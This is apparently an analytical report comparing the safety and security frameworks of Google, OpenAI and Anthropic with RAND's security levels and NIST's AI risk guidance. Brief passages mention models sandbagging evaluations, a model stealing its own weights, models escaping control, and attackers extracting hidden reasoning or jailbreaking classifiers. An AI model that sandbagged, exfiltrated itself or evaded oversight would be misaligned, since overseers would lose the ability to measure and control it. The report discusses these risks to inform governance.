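| Substantially accelerate AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society | The acceleration comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater abilities | None given |

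Level 3 may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. At level 4, Google may also isolate the weights and strengthen the security of its data centres. Google does not recommend level 5 in any case, although it says the theft of a model that automates AI research could be catastrophic.

Google's reason concerning weapons is the weakest of its four for not going higher, because it assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. A terrorist group with little money probably can't break into Google, but a criminal syndicate could, and might sell the weights or post them online, where the terrorists could download them for free. Google might reply that 2+ already includes measures against wealthy criminals, but then it would be relying on those measures, and the terrorists' lack of skill would matter much less.

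Google mentions the burden on innovation in four of its five explanations. For cyberattacks, manipulation and accelerated research, it treats this burden as a reason against higher security, and for full automation it accepts that the burden may be substantial. Strict controls slow researchers down because, for example, an engineer who needs a colleague's approval each time she loads a model will run fewer experiments. Google gives no figure for the burden or for the risk that a higher security level would remove, so an outsider can't check whether it struck the right balance.

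These levels are recommendations to the whole industry. Google can proceed with a model whose security is below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate for another reason, such as parity with comparable models. Google also adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level, and it expects its own measures to change considerably. If Google said it had reached level 3, we would therefore know which attackers it hoped to stop but not what measures it was using to stop them.

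### OpenAI's controls

In Appendix C.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead lists practices it requires for every High model, without naming a particular attacker. The practices fall under six headings: threat modelling, layered defence, access management, secure development and supply chain, operational security, and auditing.

An employee who tries to copy the weights must log in from a managed device with more than one form of authentication, and the system records what she opens. She should have no access to the weights unless her job requires it, and even then she may still need extra approval. Separate networks and encryption make it harder to move from one system to another. Changes to critical infrastructure should need approval from several people, and security staff watch the logs day and night. OpenAI also requires regular penetration testing, checks on suppliers, and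 prompt repair of known flaws.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance document of May 2026, describes its wider security programme. It aligns the programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and with three related standards on cloud services and privacy. It lists encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast anyone can query an unreleased model, and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

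ISO 27001 is closer to NIST's risk treatment than to a security level. A company assesses its own risks, chooses controls, and has the people responsible for each risk approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. An outside body then certifies that the company follows this process. The certificate is useful evidence of good management, but a company can earn one without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

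In its review of the framework, AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. It also asked for transparent external audits, or at least the results of attempted break-ins, and for a principle that even staff should find it very hard to download the weights. The 2026 document partly meets the last request through multi-party approval. But a reader still can't tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop, and therefore which risks of theft it has accepted.

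The framework lists no controls for Critical models. When OpenAI first suspected that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and paused work that did not meet the stricter rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not describe the enhancements. When it confirmed the rating in September, OpenAI named two routes to severe harm that it had to cover: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. The omission of theft is surprising, because a thief with Astra's weights would have a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, without OpenAI's monitoring.

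### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its successor

Anthropic's older standard came closest to answering AI Lab Watch's question. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied it to Claude Opus 4. In addition to its deployment requirements, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights, including attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. This security requirement excluded states that targeted the company specifically. Shortly before activation, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state.

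One of Anthropic's controls took advantage of the weights' large file size by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under 15 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. With a limit of one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff a fair chance of noticing.

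As of December 2026, the latest known version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. It moves the safety levels to notes in an appendix. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the company's own Roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic made this split partly because it doubted that one company could meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND's judgement about security level 5 supports that doubt.

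Anthropic's security commitments now consist largely of goals and disclosures. Its first Roadmap included "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to secure information. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched these projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. This makes sense if the model itself might steal the weights. But goals and reports give readers less to hold Anthropic to than ASL-3 did, because under ASL-3 the company had said in advance which attackers it must be able to stop.

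### What the companies have achieved, and who checks

The most detailed recent claims come from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would delay training its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

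That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it representative of what AI tools are now finding across the industry, and said no incident had prompted the delay. But a company can have every control on its list and still have vulnerabilities that nobody has found, so if some of the issues were serious, they may have gone unnoticed while Anthropic believed it met ASL-3.

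The delay also gives a rough idea of how much security work can slow innovation. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. He may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research after it tightened the isolation of its training systems (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The isolation is meant to prevent a single compromised system from giving an intruder access to the internet or to other internal networks.

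Former and current employees have criticised OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with the matter told reporters that staff had warned for years about lax controls, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions are evidence that its security programme is working. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

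The case shows why it matters whether a standard covers insiders. If a company excludes its most trusted employees from the threats it must withstand, it leaves out people who could do great damage. The case doesn't show that anyone stole OpenAI's weights. The complaints concern code and research secrets, and the engineer has only been charged.

Most outside checks cover something narrower than whether a thief would succeed in stealing the weights. OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. It also promises, in Appendix C.3, to publish summaries of its audit findings. Google tests its infrastructure with simulated attacks but does not promise to publish the results. Outside reviewers can examine Anthropic's Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which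 helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

None of the three companies appears to have published an outside assessment that places it on RAND's scale. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help a thief, but an auditor could publish the level without the weaknesses. Amodei now wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems.

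### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST has its own catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls and enhancements, Special Publication 800-53, which is much older than the AI RMF. Federal agencies must use it, but it is optional for everyone else. The latest known revision is the fifth, published in 2020 and slightly updated in August 2025. OpenAI says its security practices align with the catalogue.

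An agency rates a system as low, moderate or high by how much harm a breach would do. It then takes a ready-made set of controls for that rating, adjusts the set to its circumstances, and fills in the blanks NIST leaves in many controls. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system to see whether each control works.

For example, one enhancement in the catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation chooses. If a developer listed "copying model weights", an assessor could try to copy them without a second person's approval, and the developer would fail if the attempt succeeded. A claim such as "can stop a cybercrime syndicate" is harder to test. But the developer could leave copying off its list and still pass.

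RAND's levels identify the attackers who remain a threat, but it is hard to verify that a developer has reached a given level. NIST's controls are easier to verify, but completing the list does not show which attackers could still get in. A developer could use both by first choosing an attacker to defend against and then publishing the controls it expects to stop that attacker. Google has done the first of these, and OpenAI has done much of the second.

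NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general, so it has also proposed overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls that NIST has adjusted for one kind of system. In August 2025 it published a concept paper with five proposed uses:

- generative AI, such as chat assistants
- predictive AI
- single AI agents
- groups of AI agents
- the work of AI developers

The overlay for developers matters most because it could specify which controls should protect weights during training. It is unclear whether NIST had finished any of the five overlays by December 2026. A completed overlay would still be voluntary for private companies, but it would give auditors a common list of controls, which RAND's levels and the developers' frameworks do not.

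### Copying a model without its weights

Even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A rival can do this without permission by sending many questions to a public model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the new model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

OpenAI worries most about its models' hidden reasoning, which is especially useful as training data. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered that reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model, and securing its weights was not enough to keep its most sensitive outputs from leaking.

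### Open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, security can no longer keep them from outsiders. Google allows publication even for a model that has reached a critical capability level, if the company judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. That judgement can replace the recommended security level.

Researchers can study an open model in detail, and hospitals or small companies can run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Google would still have to find the residual risk of the release acceptable after deployment safeguards, as it would for any other external release. But users can remove those safeguards, and although Google can keep improving them after release, it cannot update other people's copies.

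In risk treatment terms, a developer that releases a model's weights openly accepts a risk permanently. Most decisions to accept a risk are easier to reverse. If the pharmacy chain accepts 200 wrong doses a year and then finds the true number is 2,000, it can switch the assistant off the same day. Under MANAGE 2.4 of the AI RMF, NIST expects organisations to have a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves badly. A developer can't deactivate the copies of an open model, even if it withdraws the model from its own website.

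The developer also accepts risks it could not measure at release. Someone may later find a better way to train the model, or connect it to tools that do not yet exist. Google includes later improvements in capability among the factors its staff may consider, but for an open model they would have to forecast those improvements for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights.

This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for open release than for a release the developer can withdraw. A developer could, for example, offer the model on its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse it, and let specialists try to train it for harmful purposes before deciding whether to publish the weights. OpenAI already lists gradual release to wider groups of users as a possible safeguard. Google's condition for open release requires only a judgement that the benefits are greater, not a trial of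 this kind.

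## How do the frameworks mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept risk?

A developer that publishes a model's weights clearly accepts a risk, but most other rules in the frontier frameworks are harder to match to NIST's four responses because the companies seldom use NIST's terms. Google and OpenAI are recent exceptions. Version 3.1 of Google's framework has a section called "Risk Acceptance Determination", and OpenAI has a similar one in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, where it names the AI RMF as an influence.

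### Comparison with the Manage function

MANAGE 1.1 to 1.4 mostly concern the decision to launch. Three other parts of the function, explained in NIST's Playbook, matter more once the system is in use. Under MANAGE 2.3, an organisation follows procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk. Under MANAGE 2.4, it has ways to replace or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and the staff responsible for this know it is their job. Under MANAGE 4.1, it follows a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incident response and decommissioning.

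In the table below, "close" means that the developer promises roughly what NIST describes, "partial" that it promises some of it, and "absent" that no rule in its framework serves that purpose. OpenAI's column combines its Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's column covers version 3.4 of its policy.

| Part of Manage | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
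| 1.1 Decide whether to proceed | Partial: leaders decide on release, but no rule makes them weigh the benefits | Partial: reviewers decide on release, but the rules mention benefits mainly for open weights | Close: each Risk Report explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| 1.2 Prioritise risks | Close: five criteria select the risks and two levels rank them | Close: the severity of the harm separates tracked from critical levels | Partial: four threats have thresholds, but there is no stated method of ranking them |
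| 1.3 Plan responses | Partial: detailed for High models, but no written safeguards for Critical ones | Close: staff prepare a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | Close: the Roadmap covers future safeguards and Risk Reports cover current ones |
| 1.4 Document residual risk | Partial: OpenAI assesses it but may publish only a summary | Partial: Google assesses it but does not promise to publish | Close: public Risk Reports cover the risk left after mitigation |
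| 2.3 Respond to unknown risks | Close: an incident plan runs from detection to root cause | Partial: Google looks for new kinds of risk but describes no response procedure | Partial: Anthropic promises extra analysis of some new models |
| 2.4 Deactivate a system | Partial: response teams can contain an incident, but nothing says when a model must be withdrawn | Absent: staff may revise safeguards after release, but there is no withdrawal procedure | Absent: there are rules for delaying models but none for withdrawing them |
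| 4.1 Monitor after release | Close: automated detection, human review, user reports and incident response | Partial: monitoring may lead to a new assessment, with few details | Partial: continual attack testing and regular reports, but no appeals or decommissioning |

Suppose a chemist discovers, a month after a model's release, that it can design a poison when she connects it to laboratory software, a risk the company hadn't tested for. If she reported this to OpenAI, staff would rate its severity, look for the root cause and decide whether the law requires them to tell the authorities. Google might revise its risk assessment and safeguards, but its framework doesn't specify who would act or how quickly.

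Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so readers might wait half a year to learn about a new danger in an old model. It promises an earlier analysis only if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model or discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic would presumably fix the problem anyway, since it uses bug bounties and threat intelligence to find weaknesses, but its policy sets no procedure for doing so.

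MANAGE 2.4 is the weakest row for all three companies. They can all switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but none has written down the level of risk at which it must. NIST suggests doing so when, for example, a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance or nobody can find a workable fix in time. It also suggests criteria for bringing the system back. A trigger written in advance would be especially useful because withdrawing a released model is harder than delaying its launch, since paying customers depend on it.

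Under MANAGE 4.1, NIST includes appeals, which would help a vaccine researcher whose questions a classifier keeps blocking. Neither Google nor Anthropic describes an appeals process, although Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Anthropic does better on regular red-teaming, which NIST also suggests. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties it ran between April and September 2026, and judged in October that it had met the goal.

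### Safeguards are mitigation, and halting is avoidance

Safeguard levels mitigate risk, because the model keeps its dangerous ability and the developer tries to make harm less likely. OpenAI makes the same point in its change log: "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A stricter level, whether of the ASL-3 or the RAND kind, means more mitigation. Even a classifier meant to block a whole topic only mitigates risk in practice, since some jailbreaks will succeed.

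OpenAI's halt on developing Critical models is the clearest written case of avoidance. Google's security condition for further development can also stop work on a model. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations that depend on its competitors.

How much risk a developer avoids depends on what it stops. If it withholds a finished model from the public, it avoids misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the weights and its own staff could still give the model too much freedom. If it never trains the model, it avoids all of these risks. Accounts of Anthropic's decision of 30 November 2026 differ on what the company stopped. Mathur describes a delay in training the next model, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in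 release alone would leave the risks of internal use in place.

Most avoidance of this kind is also temporary. A developer that delays training a model for six weeks avoids the risk only for those six weeks. After that it depends on the safeguards it built in the meantime, so the delay is best judged by how much those safeguards improved. Reuters reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which avoids the risk of release only while the model stays shelved.

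### Can a developer transfer the risk of a catastrophe?

Transferring a risk changes who pays for a loss but doesn't necessarily make the loss less likely. When the pharmacy chain had its supplier cover the cost of leaks, the chain reduced its own financial risk, but customers' private chats were just as likely to leak online.

A frontier developer faces losses of its own, such as lawsuits, fines and departing customers, and can transfer some of them. The much larger loss in a biological attack falls on people who have no contract with the developer.

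Terms of use do little to protect the people an attack would harm. If a user agrees not to build weapons and then breaks that agreement, the company can close his account and perhaps argue in court that he alone is to blame. But a contract won't deter someone planning a mass murder, and he could never compensate thousands of victims.

Vetted access is more useful, but it works as mitigation because good vetting lets in fewer malicious users. A contract might also require a customer, such as a private laboratory, to pay for any damage its staff cause, but the same people would fall ill if a staff member released a pathogen anyway.

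Insurance is the best candidate for a real transfer of risk, since an insurer could pay the victims. However, a $2 billion policy would cover less than 1 per cent of a $300 billion loss, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and no policy can undo deaths. An insurer might require better safeguards before selling a policy, but that benefit would again come from mitigation. None of the three frameworks includes insurance among its responses to severe risk, though NIST suggests that organisations review their insurance policies.

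A release is more accurately described as a transfer of risk from the developer to the public. The developer earns the revenue, while outsiders bear most of the possible harm without having agreed to it. Google partly relies on this transfer when it counts on "social adaptation" to limit the damage from a stolen cyberattack model, since other people would have to do much of the adapting. OpenAI promises to contribute to better cyberdefence and, for Critical biological models, to pandemic preparedness, which would help the public cope with the risk they would still bear.

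When outsiders could be harmed, a developer can only reduce the risk, give up the activity that creates it, or accept the remaining risk on their behalf.

### The written conditions for acceptance

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced what it called "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" with version 3.0 of its framework. In version 3.1, Google sets different conditions for different kinds of model:

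- If a model is below every threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.
- If a model has reached a level for misuse, its weights need adequate security before development continues. Google must also judge the residual risk acceptable before any external release.
- If a model has reached a critical level for automating AI research, the same conditions apply, and Google must also judge the residual risk acceptable before high-risk uses inside the company.
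- If a model has reached the tracked level for evading oversight, Google can find the risk acceptable in the same way, or by judging that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

Google's condition for misuse covers only external release, so a Google employee could use a model that can help with a biological weapon before anyone has added safeguards against that use. Google considers background checks and limits on access sufficient for the danger from its own staff, so it requires nothing more at present and accepts the remaining risk.

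Under sections 2.3 and 2.5 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff compare the model with a series of risk tiers, add a safety margin, and consider the scale and probability of the harm that could still occur with safeguards in place. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds enough further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why and records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

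That last requirement is the best idea in the three frameworks' rules on accepting risk. For example, OpenAI might justify releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge by arguing that its classifiers stop every known jailbreak. It would then have to record that this argument fails if somebody finds a jailbreak that gets past all of them. Staff would know which warning signs to watch for. But OpenAI does not promise to withdraw the model if one appears. For models covered by the EU AI Act, it promises to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate.

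OpenAI also leaves "acceptable" undefined. Its document indicates severity by covering risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, but it sets no maximum probability. A one-in-ten chance of such an incident and a one-in-a-million chance could both be acceptable under this wording.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify that risk. OpenAI and Google instead compare the remaining risk with a limit, at least in principle.

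The two tests can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives, but would also speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives. A developer that weighs benefits against risks would release it, but one that limits the chance of such a catastrophe to one in ten thousand would not, however many lives the research might save.

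NIST's guidelines suggest using two tests together. Under MANAGE 1.1 an organisation weighs risks against benefits, and under MEASURE 2.6 it checks that residual risk is within its tolerance. Anthropic's written rule is closer to the first test, and OpenAI's and Google's rules are closer to the second. Relying on either test alone may be unwise. Weighing risks against benefits is also open to abuse when the company that estimates the benefits will earn money from them, or when the people saved are not the people put at risk.

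Anthropic partly makes up for having no limit of its own by publishing recommendations for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Its Risk Reports must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where applicable, whether it meets the matching standard, but Anthropic could report that it falls short and still go ahead.

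### Acceptance by default

A model below every threshold needs no such argument. Google considers it acceptable because it "should not possess" the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is neither High nor Critical, and recommend no further action, if its scores on the automated tests stay below preset levels.

This is sensible when the tests are right, because a model with weak abilities doesn't need a safety case. When a test misses a dangerous ability, however, the developer unknowingly accepts the model's inherent risk. It adds no special safeguards, and nobody has to sign off on the risk because none was recorded.

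If tests miss even a few dangerous models, those models could account for most of the risk. In a hypothetical case, ten models could each help a novice make a weapon, and each has an inherent risk of 100 units. Tests identify nine, and strong safeguards cut the risk of each to 5 units, for a total of 45. The tests miss the tenth, so its risk stays at 100 units, more than twice the total for the other nine. The real gap would be smaller, because developers give every model some ordinary safeguards. Still, the developer in this example would reduce risk more by improving its tests than by strengthening the safeguards on the nine models it caught.

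Tests can miss an ability if the testers don't get the best performance out of the model. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available supporting software. The model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

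Some models may not get a full assessment. Google can skip its full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its reviewers judge the residual risk acceptable. It fully assesses later versions of a model only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. These exceptions save effort on models that are probably safe, but they rely on earlier judgements still being correct.

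A category of risk can also fall outside the thresholds entirely. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is odd, because a risk that nobody can measure can still be large. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure. OpenAI does something similar with its "research categories", which include sandbagging and the ability to act for long periods without human direction, but these have no High or Critical thresholds. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release, so it accepts some of that risk before assessing it.

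Safety margins are the main protection against these errors. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026, announcing after a few days of striking test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Anthropic had used the same approach for Claude Opus 4. This policy adds protection when there is doubt, which is right because a missed ability could lead to thousands of deaths, while a false alarm wastes some money and time.

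Google sets an alert threshold slightly before each critical level as a margin. If a model reaches the alert but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert. That makes sense if they set the first alert too low, but a developer that moved it every time a model reached it would soon have no margin left.

OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's ability as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, but it also says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These positions are in tension, because a score that shows only the least a model can do can't by itself show that the model is safe. OpenAI could resolve this by requiring a wide gap between the score and the threshold. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how wide they should be.

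### Marginal risk

The conditions above concern the risk of a developer's own model, but all three companies also allow themselves to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

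These conditions are demanding, but section 4.2 applies the same idea less strictly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether any set of safeguards is sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. Section 4.2 does not require rigorous confirmation or an announcement, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without using section 4.3.

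Google sets no conditions like OpenAI's on its use of rivals' models, either in its residual risk assessment or when it settles for matching their security. (The EU's code for AI developers has its own rule on comparable models.)

A rival's carelessness can weaken a company's response to a dangerous model, but it cannot easily change the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. Google measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. If both companies instead compared each new model with the latest rival model, every model might look like a small step and none would ever count as dangerous.

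### An example with five developers

The case for considering marginal risk is that one developer's restraint may achieve very little. In a hypothetical example, five developers have equally capable models, and attackers can switch between them. If none of the developers has strong safeguards, the chance of a successful attack is 10 per cent a year. The figures below are invented, but they reflect attackers' ability to keep switching until only well-protected models are left.

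| Developers with strong safeguards | Chance of an attack in a year | Reduction from the last one to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| One | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| Two | 9.5% | 0.3 points |
| Three | 9.0% | 0.5 points |
| Four | 7.5% | 1.5 points |
| Five | 1.0% | 6.5 points |

The first developer to adopt strong safeguards pays for them and inconveniences some honest customers, but reduces the danger by only a fiftieth. It might reasonably think that the money would do more good elsewhere.

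The objection is that the other four can reason in the same way. Suppose each developer will adopt strong safeguards only if they reduce the yearly risk by at least one percentage point. If no developer had safeguards, none would adopt them, and the risk would stay at 10 per cent. If all five already had them, any one that dropped them would add 6.5 points, so all five would keep them and the risk would stay at 1 per cent. The same rule could therefore lead to ten times the risk, depending only on where the developers started.

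So marginal reasoning gives a poor answer when each developer takes the others' behaviour as fixed, but a much better one when they can make promises that depend on one another. If each of the five agreed to adopt strong safeguards once the others did, and an outsider could check that they had, they could move from 10 per cent to 1 per cent together. A law requiring all five to adopt strong safeguards would have the same effect.

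OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps a little. If all five developers kept the same promise, they could not all weaken their safeguards below one another's. But if one careless developer did not keep it and set a very low standard, the other four could weaken their safeguards almost to that level.

The argument also depends on attackers being able to switch to a rival's model, so it is much weaker when the danger comes from a developer's own systems. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 2 per cent chance each year that one of its models escapes control and causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 per cent. A laboratory that eliminated its own risk would reduce the total by nearly two percentage points, whatever the others did. Google omits rivals' models from its listed factors for automated research and misalignment, which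 fits this reasoning, though Google does not explain the omission.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pledge that did not depend on its rivals in this way. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, traces the pledge to the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

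The pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. But a company that drops a public pledge has to do so in public and explain itself, so even a revisable pledge constrains the company somewhat.

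Anthropic now argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the example of the five developers, in which one company's restraint still did a little good. The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and its research is worth the added risk of its models. Every developer is likely to believe both things about itself. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

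The present policy describes three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, clearly have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
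| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help create a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise to delay.

The table also leaves out the situation that prompted the change, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". This is probably also the most likely situation, since the leading companies are close together and one careless competitor rules out the second row.

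*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected to the loss of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made anyway, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively. These decisions are good evidence of how Anthropic's present leaders behave. A pledge would matter more if those leaders left or if a future delay were far more costly.

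In place of the pledge, Anthropic has rules about disclosure. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish four things:

- a comparison of its abilities and safeguards with its competitors'
- the part this comparison played in its decision
- any benefits of continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

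Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. Readers would at least learn how much of the case depended on other companies' behaviour. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that the added risk is small. Google has no comparable rules.

### Does the AI RMF allow marginal reasoning?

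NIST's Manage function has no rule on marginal risk, but parts of it could support the developers' approach. NIST notes in the Playbook that existing industry practices often inform an organisation's risk tolerance, so a developer could argue that it tolerates more risk because its competitors do. MANAGE 1.1 also allows benefits to count, so Anthropic could include the value of keeping a careful company at the frontier.

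NIST's definitions of risk and residual risk are less helpful to developers, because they do not subtract harm that rivals might have caused anyway. In the example of the five developers, suppose none has strong safeguards and attackers use all five models equally. Each model is then involved in 2 percentage points of the 10 per cent risk, although any one developer could reduce the total by only 0.2 points. Under MANAGE 1.4, each developer should record the full 2 points, and may mention the 0.2 when explaining why it accepted that risk.

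Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk fits this reading well, but Google's method fits less well because it considers rivals' models in the residual risk assessment itself. If Google found a low residual risk, a reader could not tell whether Google's safeguards were strong or its competitors' safeguards were weak.

NIST's passage on stopping work when catastrophic risks are present is stricter still, since it makes no exception for a developer whose competitors continue. But the guidelines apply to one organisation at a time, and nobody is responsible for adding up the results. All five developers could follow NIST's advice on documentation, record their 2 percentage points and judge them tolerable, while the chance of an attack stayed at 10 per cent.

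## How can the risk left after safeguards be estimated?

A developer has to estimate a figure like those 2 percentage points with little help from past attacks, because the kinds of attack that frontier frameworks cover have rarely or never happened. The developer has to combine tests of its safeguards with estimates of how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed, and how much harm they will do.

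Google lists what its staff might consider in version 3.1 of its framework, which was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page in July 2026. For misuse, the list has five factors:

- how well the safeguards work
- the likelihood and consequences of misuse, of later improvements in the model's abilities, and of someone circumventing or disabling the safeguards
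- the scale of the release
- the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and how severe the results were

For automated AI research and misalignment, Google drops the factor about other models and adds the model's own tendency to misbehave.

Google says an assessment "could take into account" these factors, so none is compulsory, and it gives no formula for combining them. It expects some inputs to come from tests and the rest from expert estimates. Two reviewers could agree about every factor in general terms and still reach opposite conclusions about a release. If they put even rough numbers on the factors, they would at least see where they disagreed.

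### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how many deaths a year its model would add through one kind of biological attack. A simple formula is:

added expected deaths a year = N × (1 − e) × (p1 − p0) × H

Here N is the number of attempts a year, and e is the share of them in which the safeguards block the attacker from getting the model's help. An attacker succeeds with probability p1 with that help and p0 without it, and H is the number of deaths per successful attack. A blocked attacker can still carry on without the model, but the chance of success is then p0, so the model has added no risk.

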